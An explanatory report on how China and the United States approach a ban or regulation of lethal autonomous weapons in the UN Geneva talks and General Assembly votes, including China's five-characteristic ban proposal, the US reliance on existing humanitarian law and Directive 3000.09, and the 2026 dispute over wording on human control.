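# China and the United States on banning lethal autonomous weapons at the UN

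## The Geneva talks and how they decide

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict them, mostly in Geneva and under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). China says it supports a legal ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapon. The United States opposes any new treaty and holds that existing law is enough. A single state can stop a decision in the Geneva talks by objecting.

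### The convention and the weapons

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework treaty to which states add protocols, each a separate binding agreement that bans or restricts one kind of weapon. There are five so far, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). A protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the obvious precedent because it banned a weapon that no one had yet used. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to a Japanese news report based on the adopted documents of that year's conference (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). States have not added a protocol since 2003.

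States argued for years over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the expert group on LAWS (the GGE), describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The text that states agreed on in September 2026 keeps the core of this description. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, it also excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the moment of the strike.

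That exclusion rules out many weapons. A remote-controlled drone does not count as LAWS, however advanced it is, because its operator watches a video feed, picks a target and fires. A homing missile is also excluded if its crew chose the target and when to fire. Automatic weapons are harder to distinguish from autonomous ones. A landmine kills with no operator present, but it reacts to a fixed trigger, such as weight on a plate, without identifying a target. An autonomous weapon compares its sensor data with a target profile, such as a type of vehicle or a human being, and attacks when it finds a match. People disagree about how to classify systems between the two, such as ship-defence guns that fire at any fast incoming object.

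The practical difference is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will hit, or when and where, according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war.

This lack of knowledge is a problem under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander who does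 not know what a weapon will strike, or who will be nearby, has trouble making any of these judgments.

The governments in Geneva accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree on whether it is sufficient. Many of those who consider it insufficient favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning weapons whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict and weapons that target people, and limiting the use of all other autonomous weapons. Governments that endorse two tiers can still want very different treaties, because they can disagree about which weapons to ban.

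### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at the end of 2016 at a Review Conference, which is normally held every five years and can set a new course for the treaty. The GGE began work in 2017 and is open to all CCW parties. In 2019 states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that accountability cannot pass from people to machines.

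After that, progress consisted largely of changes to the group's mandate, the sentence or two that tell it what to produce. The 2021 Review Conference asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called this ambiguous and far short of what was needed. In 2023 the parties went further and told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). In diplomatic usage, an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Leaving that choice open let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text while expecting different outcomes.

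It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if it could, but it needed the full three years. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks, so it became known as the "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already good enough to start negotiations on. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

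The group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks the following week in the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported it on 5 September. Under the text, states should use LAWS within a responsible chain of human command. They should limit an operation's target types, duration, area and scale, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

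In den Bosch called the agreement "a monumental result". At the same meeting, Austria's delegate said it fell well below expectations because a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. The United States was responsible for some of those deletions. The ICRC objected that states had not agreed on the content of any new prohibition or restriction and had mostly restated general principles of IHL. The list of contents suggests that this is right. If so, the text contains much of the regulating tier and almost nothing of the banning one.

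### One objection is enough

The next decision was up to the Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026. The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice a proposal passes only if no party objects. Unlike many international bodies, it cannot fall back on a majority vote when talks stall, even on questions of procedure (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*).

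Russia had used this power repeatedly. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that in 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers, so the whole annual meeting had to be held informally. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. In the week before the Review Conference, two meetings on existing protocols ended without an agenda because Russia wanted observers confined to a slot at the end of the day. Its target was the European Union, which sits as an observer and often uses its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The United States objected to the Russian conditions, so the two countries did not act as a bloc on everything. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference, and the parties never adopted one.

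States still had a draft mandate to discuss. In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed holding 25 days of negotiations and finishing a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, offered a slower version, with 15 days of talks a year and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority backed Schialer's version early in the conference week. The account of what happened to it in the closed meetings afterwards comes mainly from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026).

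| When | What the group would do | What it would work on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 October | negotiate | a draft protocol, by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | a plain protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
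| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | an instrument |

On Friday night the pro-treaty majority made concessions to win the support of Russia and the United States. By two in the morning it had given up the guarantee of a binding result. Russia still objected, reportedly to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold attributes the earlier weakening of the text to the United States and Russia together.

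Løvold favours a treaty, and some of this account comes from informal conversations. The final document names no objectors, but earlier public statements by Russia and the United States fit the account well. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the group "should remain a forum for discussions". The United States submitted a paper on 4 November asking for a non-binding document and a five-year process. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States. Løvold's account does not list China among the objectors. China's delegate had asked in September for a "mutually acceptable mandate", a phrase that could cover almost any of the rows above.

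According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the adopted final document, the group must now draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that sets out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. It will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report, due at the CCW's annual meeting in 2028, will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and therefore whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group meets for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed. The 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair reports on progress to the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November.

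*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release in which Switzerland, which presided over the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are defensible. The group's task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty: in 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, and it adopted that convention five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the legal status of an instrument on LAWS is as open as it was in 2023. Because the group can recommend a protocol only by consensus, either the United States or Russia can block that recommendation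 in 2028.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block a resolution there. Its resolutions cannot compel the CCW to do anything, but they put every government's preference on record. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023, first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. In the full Assembly, 152 states voted in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024 (Podar, 2024, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). In 2025, 164 states did.

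The request to the CCW has become more direct. In 2025 the resolution called on the parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes it. The 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". China and the United States voted the same way both times in the First Committee:

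| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | abstained | against |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | abstained | against |

In 2026 the other four votes against came from Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The American vote follows directly from the American position, but China's abstention is harder to explain. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum for the subject and supported negotiating a legally binding instrument there "when the conditions are mature". A year later the resolution called for negotiations in that same forum on an "instrument", which need not be a treaty. China is unlikely to have abstained because of the venue, so it probably did so because it considered conditions not yet mature. This leaves open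 what conditions China is waiting for, given that it says it wants a ban.

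## China's position: ban a narrow class, regulate the rest

China is waiting above all for an agreed definition of LAWS. In China's fullest account of its case, the three-page *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) for the GGE, it called that definition the key to negotiating any practical controls. The technology has civilian as well as military uses, and China expected disagreements to multiply as the talks broadened, so it wanted the group to deal only with "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload".

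China also argued that broad bans would harm legitimate defence. An attack involves observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and a weapon can do some of these autonomously without striking indiscriminately. A reconnaissance drone, for example, can fly itself without killing anyone. Autonomy also makes a weapon less dependent on its operators and better able to survive and adapt in battle, which China regards as a proper military aim. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend". If he is right, governments can only choose how to regulate it.

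Finally, China prefers the CCW as the forum because the major powers belong to it, as Gerald Mako of Cambridge University explains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). A treaty without them would bind few of the countries best able to build these weapons. The CCW's consensus rule also protects China by letting it block any proposal it opposes.

Many military powers could agree to all of this. The controversy is about which weapons China would ban and which it would regulate.

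### How a definition became a ban

China has changed its position several times. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes a December 2016 paper in which China supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS "to fill the legal gap". In its next paper, in April 2018, China left out that support and recommended only "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It also described LAWS by five features: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. A weapon that lacked any one of these, such as one with a working off switch, would not have counted as LAWS.

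On 13 April 2018, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), now called Stop Killer Robots, counted China among 26 states that supported a ban.

China's offer was narrower than that count suggests. Kania reports that the campaign itself noted the delegation's emphasis that the ban was "limited to use only". China and every other party could have gone on developing, building and stockpiling the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took this as a sign that diplomacy was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons. The two announcements did not strictly conflict, though, because a ban on use would not prohibit a development contest.

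It is less clear what China would ban today. In 2022 it wrote of an instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", without specifying whether that meant their use or their development, and suggested following the protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol forbids its parties to use the lasers or transfer them to anyone, but not to develop or produce them. If China intends to follow the protocol exactly, its ban would now cover transfer as well as use, but would still allow development and production.

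In December 2021, between these two papers, China gave the Sixth Review Conference a broader position paper on military AI. Its ambassador, Li Song, called it China's first proposal on regulating military AI, according to Xinhua (2021). The paper covered research, development and deployment as well as use. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reports that Li asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". These appeals concerned how states should behave and did not settle which weapons a treaty should ban.

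In its 2022 paper, China kept the five features from 2018 almost word for word, but used them to define only the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should prohibit, rather than all LAWS. It proposed regulating a second class of "acceptable" ones. This class brought in weapons that the 2018 definition had excluded, though states would be allowed to keep them.

### Two classes and the gap between them

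An unacceptable weapon, as China described it in 2022, has these characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough payload, and has the means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once the operation has started, nobody can end it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
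5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect.

Two consecutive paragraphs of the paper are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 11 introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which suggests that other features could also make a weapon unacceptable. Paragraph 12 then proposes a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Read strictly, paragraph 12 commits China to banning weapons that have all five and leaves open what to do about a weapon that has four. Most critics take it to mean that a weapon must have all five to be banned. On that reading, adding features to the open-ended list would narrow the ban further, because a weapon would have to meet more conditions.

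In China's view, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. China asked countries to train the people who develop and use these weapons and to keep humans involved throughout each weapon's life. Each country would decide on its own measures "based on their own national situation".

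The table shows how these terms would apply to five hypothetical weapons. It uses critics' reading of the tests, in which the task begins after launch. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control throughout | No way to stop it | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
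| Loitering munition that a supervisor can recall | yes | no | no | no | no | acceptable, if it can comply with IHL |
| Drone that picks its own target after losing its data link | yes | no | yes, once the link is gone | no | no | neither |
| Missile with no data link that searches for tanks | yes | yes | yes | no | no | neither |
| The same missile, searching for human beings | yes | yes | yes | arguable | no | neither |
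| A missile that changes its own targeting rules in flight and ends up attacking anything | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | unacceptable |

The recallable munition is the easy case because its supervisor need only be able to call off a strike, not approve each one. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues similarly that China's terms in general are more consistent with human supervision than with requiring a human to approve every target.

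The drone in the second row is harder to classify. An operator flies it towards the front, an enemy jams the signal, and the onboard software chooses a vehicle that matches its target profile. The drone does not meet the second test, the absence of human control "during the entire process", because someone controlled it for part of the mission. It also does not meet the fourth or fifth test. But nobody can suspend it after the signal fails, so it is not acceptable either.

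The tank-hunting missile falls outside the ban because it looks for a specific kind of target and its software stays the same, even though no human controls it at any point after launch and nobody can stop it. This gap therefore does not depend on a quibble about the word "entire".

The missile that hunts people is the most troubling of the five. It cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, so using it near civilians would be unlawful. But it would fall outside China's ban because it does not learn, and a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. This is true even if it is highly indiscriminate, which is the fourth characteristic. One could argue that it is not indiscriminate in China's sense, because it ignores everything except people. The last missile would also fall outside the ban if its manufacturer added a reliable abort command.

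China could close the gap by treating every autonomous weapon that is not acceptable as unacceptable, as its proposal to divide them into two categories suggests. The ban would then cover any autonomous weapon that lacks a way for humans to suspend it at any time, making it about as wide as many treaty supporters want. But China has called for a legal prohibition only on weapons with all five characteristics. A reader could therefore find support in the same paper for a wide ban, based on its definition of "acceptable", or a tiny one, based on paragraph 12.

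### Is there anything in the banned class?

Kania argued in 2018 that a ban on weapons with the five features could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise everything else, including fully autonomous weapons that lack at least one of those features. A commander is unlikely to want a weapon that nobody can stop, that attacks regardless of target and that develops in unexpected ways, because it would endanger the commander's own troops. Kania thought the Chinese military unlikely to unleash such a weapon, because its command culture prioritises central control and it is reluctant to give even human subordinates much autonomy. If so, the ban would restrict China very little.

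She also found that the Chinese military had used a far wider concept at home. Its 2011 dictionary of military technology described an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. All five weapons in the table would plausibly fit that description. China's military therefore had a workable description of the broader class. This does not prove bad faith, since a dictionary and a proposal for a ban have different purposes.

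In interviews with researchers, Chinese delegates to the GGE have rejected the description of the ban as "narrow." They argue that technology is advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a fair reply to the objection that the second characteristic is science fiction, and the blinding-laser protocol was also meant to ban a weapon before anyone used it. But the reply does not address the requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics at once. The ban would not cover the tank-hunting missile, for example, even though it has no human oversight after launch.

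The other main objection is that the ban would repeat existing law. IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Any weapon with China's fourth characteristic is therefore unlawful to use, whether or not it has the other four. A new protocol could still add a ban on transfers or production, or a clear rule that is easier to invoke than a general principle. The version China offered in 2018 would have added the least, because it covered only the use of these weapons, which existing law already forbids.

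Other governments want bans that work differently. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), the State of Palestine called for a ban on any autonomous weapon that humans cannot meaningfully control or that targets people. Sri Lanka wanted to prohibit systems that operate outside human control, as well as those that target human beings directly and do not comply with IHL. In 2023 a group of mostly Latin American states had proposed a protocol against LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, as Mako recounts for the Lieber Institute.

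The people-hunting missile would fall under all of these bans. The tank-hunting missile is a less clear case. Palestine's ban would probably cover it if "meaningful" control means being able to intervene after launch, but perhaps not if a commander can exercise control by choosing an empty stretch of desert and a short flight time. The wider proposals also have definitional problems, which gives some support to China's demand for a definition first but doesn't explain why it has to be China's definition.

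China's regulated tier would therefore cover nearly every weapon that anyone is likely to build, and it is weak. Each country would choose its own rules. Mako points out that China, as a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, must review the legality of new weapons but discloses very little about these reviews. Other major powers also disclose little about theirs, so outsiders would mostly have to take a government's word that a weapon was under control. Mako also warns that commanders are harder to hold responsible when a weapon has a great deal of autonomy and the human involvement is merely "appropriate".

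### Calculation or compromise

Kania suggested that China may be ambiguous because this lets it develop autonomous weapons while sounding like a supporter of a ban. She noted that the Chinese military has a tradition of "legal warfare", or using law to constrain and discredit an adversary. Talk of a ban might pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence on the military. She raised this as a possibility, and her article contains no direct evidence of such a plan.

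Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, looked for the causes inside China. Drawing on research into how norms arise from what people and institutions routinely do, they examined Chinese practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. They found that these practices produce competing understandings of how much a human should control and how much a machine may do, which pull China's position on LAWS in different directions. As a result, China supports a legal ban but defines LAWS narrowly, separating them from the uses of AI it considers "beneficial". On this account, the inconsistency may reflect a compromise between interests rather than a trick.

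*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the domestic debate using official, military and academic sources. It identifies three principles: Chinese writers favour ethical frameworks based on national sovereignty over universal ones, give priority to human control led by the Communist Party, and use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security. The first principle closely fits China's 2022 paper, which leaves regulation to each country's "national situation". The second suggests that "human control" has a more political meaning in China than at the UN talks in Geneva. A weapon could be under the Party's central command and still give the person operating it little chance to check a target.

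The two explanations are compatible. Competing ministries could produce a vague text, and diplomats could then find the vagueness convenient. The later record suggests that China is at least content with the vagueness. Critics have complained about the all-five requirement for years, and China could correct a misunderstanding in one sentence. In his Lieber Institute article, Mako found the requirement unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 GGE sessions. He also found no new working papers or changes in rhetoric by early 2026.

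### Waiting for ripe conditions

China's recent statements have focused more on timing. In 2024 it supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and in October 2025 it used almost the same wording at the General Assembly. Mako takes this to mean that states must first agree on definitions and scope. A practical argument for that order is that negotiators who disagree about what they are banning may produce a treaty that each government interprets differently. But states normally settle definitions and scope during negotiations. If they must agree before they start, and any party can withhold agreement, a single party can keep negotiations from starting.

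Since then China has said little about a treaty. In a working paper for the November 2025 meeting of CCW parties, China (2025) supported further GGE discussions "with a view to achieving substantive progress as soon as possible". It did not mention a ban on LAWS or a binding instrument on them, and it described its demining aid in more detail. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the United Nations transcript. Sri Lanka, Panama and Palestine asked for a binding instrument in their statements at that meeting, but China did not.

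That month, the GGE had adopted a text that gave China part of what it was waiting for, a description of LAWS. The description is far broader than the five characteristics, and China did not block it. This is consistent with China's 2022 scheme, which allowed LAWS to be a broad category as long as the banned part was small. The text also weakens the argument that states could not negotiate because they had no definition. States still had not agreed on which of these weapons to prohibit.

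In October Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told the General Assembly that final responsibility must rest with people and that the weapons concerned "must remain under human control", as China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports. His four principles for military AI were human control, responsible use, inclusive consultation and "differentiated regulation". Taken literally, the human control principle would rule out at least three, and probably all four, of the missiles and drones in the table that nobody can call back. But Sun was stating a principle, and "differentiated regulation" leaves room for China's old division of these weapons into two classes. Three weeks later China abstained on the resolution that called for negotiations.

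China's part in the Review Conference in November is much harder to judge. Løvold's account of the closed meetings does not mention China, but that doesn't show whether it supported or opposed negotiations. China could have kept quiet while Russia objected whether it preferred the weaker text or was prepared to accept the stronger one.

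## The US position: existing law and no new treaty

The United States has openly opposed a treaty under presidents of both parties. Its main reason is that IHL already governs every weapon, including those not yet built. It argues that distinction, proportionality and precaution already require human judgment where it matters most, so a separate legal standard of human control is unnecessary and could rule out lawful attacks.

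### Does existing law suffice?

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out the practical side of the US case. How much human involvement a weapon needs depends on the weapon and the mission. A counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city, so one fixed threshold would suit neither. This is a good argument against a rigid rule, but most treaty supporters no longer ask for one. In 2026 their preferred phrase was "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a standard that also varies with the circumstances.

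The United States also warns that fixed standards would hold back its forces against adversaries who ignore those standards. A treaty binds only the countries that join it and changes the behaviour only of those that comply, but the same is true of IHL, which the United States considers sufficient. The argument is stronger against rules that would put a military at a real disadvantage, such as a requirement to wait for a human decision while the enemy's machines fire.

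Finally, the United States holds that commanders, operators and the officials who approve a weapon remain accountable for its use, whatever the machine does. Treaty supporters see a gap in this accountability. In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised their view that IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Even under the US principle, if a commander launches a well-tested weapon in good faith and it destroys a school bus, a court might convict no one, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. The state could still owe compensation.

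Another bus example, from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), illustrates the two sides' disagreement. An army borrows a civilian bus to transport military personnel and then returns it. The bus is a lawful target while the army is using it and a protected object afterwards, but an autonomous weapon that recognises buses may not detect the change. The ICRC would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they might kill soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

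The United States can correctly answer that attacking the returned bus is already illegal. Existing law applies to all autonomous weapons. But the existing rule leaves the commander to judge the risk, while the ICRC's rule would settle the matter in advance and forbid some attacks that are now lawful. States made the same choice when they banned blinding lasers outright instead of asking commanders to judge each use.

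### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department deliberately gave "appropriate" no fixed meaning. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

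Much of the directive sets requirements for weapons before they reach the battlefield. Developers must verify that a weapon works and test it under realistic conditions, and lawyers must review it. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this senior review, including weapons that defend ships or bases under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need.

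Mako and Al-Thani write that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system "when necessary". But the directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each target. Human judgment can mean choosing the weapon, area and time of the attack, after which the weapon finds its own targets.

These procedures are serious, and China has published nothing as detailed. But they are policy, so an administration can change them without consulting other countries. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The new version had not appeared by late September, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports.

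A contract dispute in February had already shown how the Pentagon views outside limits. The AI company Anthropic refused to let it use the company's products for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, because the Pentagon may simply not want a supplier to write its rules, and its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control. But if the law is the only outside limit the Pentagon accepts, how much the law requires matters a great deal.

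### From a code of conduct to "counterproductive"

The legal argument has barely changed. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement from Trump's first term, the United States told the GGE that understanding how IHL applies was critical to carrying out the group's guiding principles. The Biden administration kept that approach. In December 2021 it rejected a binding instrument and suggested a non-binding code of conduct. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing principles and good practices, which restated existing law and recommended measures such as legal reviews, testing and training.

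In 2023 the United States and its partners went further with *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The articles would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in accordance with IHL. They would also prohibit designing such weapons to attack civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which no human command would be responsible. Despite the treaty-like title, the sponsors presented these prohibitions as consequences of existing law.

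Under the draft articles, a weapon is illegal if it has any one disqualifying feature, whereas China's 2022 paper, as critics read it, would ban only weapons that have all five of the characteristics it lists. On that reading, an inherently indiscriminate weapon that could be switched off and did not learn would be illegal under the draft articles but fall outside China's ban. The United States, which opposes a treaty, has thus described a wider prohibited class than China, which says it wants a ban. But most of what is on the American list is already unlawful, so the United States would give up little by accepting it.

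The US position changed more in Trump's second term. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive". It rejected "centralized control and global governance over AI" and did not mention autonomous weapons. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on those weapons in 2023 but voted against the resolutions in 2025 and 2026. It also stayed away from a UN exchange on military AI in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

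The United States stayed in the Geneva talks, where the consensus rule gives it a veto. On 4 September the Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin quoted a senior diplomat as saying that the US position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that it wanted an agreement, which is probably true if the agreement resembled guidelines.

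### The dispute over "human control"

Most of the 2026 negotiation was about a few words describing the human role. Many states had once wanted "meaningful human control", and Sweden reminded the group in September that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was already a compromise. In March the US delegation refused the term "human control" altogether and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, although more than 70 states at that session supported a binding standard of human control, according to Mako and Al-Thani's Lieber Institute article.

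The US delegation explained its position at length on 1 September, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It argued that control and human judgment help a military comply with IHL but "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". Weapons have had automated controls for decades, and these give effect to decisions that people made earlier. The delegation also objected to making control depend on a person's specific finding that an attack would be lawful. It did not think the law required such a finding or that one was always possible.

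Türkiye supported the legal part of this argument. A rule of customary law needs consistent practice by states and a belief among them that they are legally bound, and Türkiye did not think human control had become such a rule. The ICRC replied that it was not proposing a new rule. It said existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This position is closer to the US view than the dispute over terminology suggests, but the ICRC considers measures such as limits on the area and duration of an attack to be mandatory, while the United States preferred a longer list from which each state could choose.

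In den Bosch sought a compromise by reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer came directly before "control". South Korea, Israel and the United Kingdom welcomed the change. Portugal objected that it could allow control without a human in the loop. Ireland offered to accept the new order if people kept the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". It wanted to prevent a single decision before launch from substituting for human judgment indefinitely. Singapore thought this implied constant control, which it considered impossible for air defence because a threat may arrive within seconds, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

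China's formula, that these weapons must always be under human control, sounds much stricter than the American one. The table applies the literal wording to weapons like those discussed under China's proposal, assuming the attack is otherwise lawful.

| Weapon | US: "good faith human judgement and care" | China: always under human control, with the ability to suspend | Ireland: capacity to act on judgment throughout |
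| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loitering munition that a supervisor can recall | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Ship-defence gun that fires within seconds but has an off switch | allowed | probably allowed | disputed |
| Missile with no data link that searches for tanks | allowed, if the commander made a careful judgment before launch | not allowed | probably not allowed |
| The same missile, searching for people | allowed on the same condition | not allowed | probably not allowed |

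The US phrase would permit all four, because a commander can exercise judgment and care before losing all contact with the weapon. China's phrase would rule out both missiles, but China uses it to describe acceptable weapons and has not proposed banning every weapon that falls outside it.

### The last day in September

By Thursday 3 September the group seemed close to agreement. Switzerland called the chair's new draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against further deletions. The US delegation thought the draft dealt well with both prohibitions and regulation. It described the remaining task, stating the law correctly, as "really a technical exercise", according to that day's United Nations transcript.

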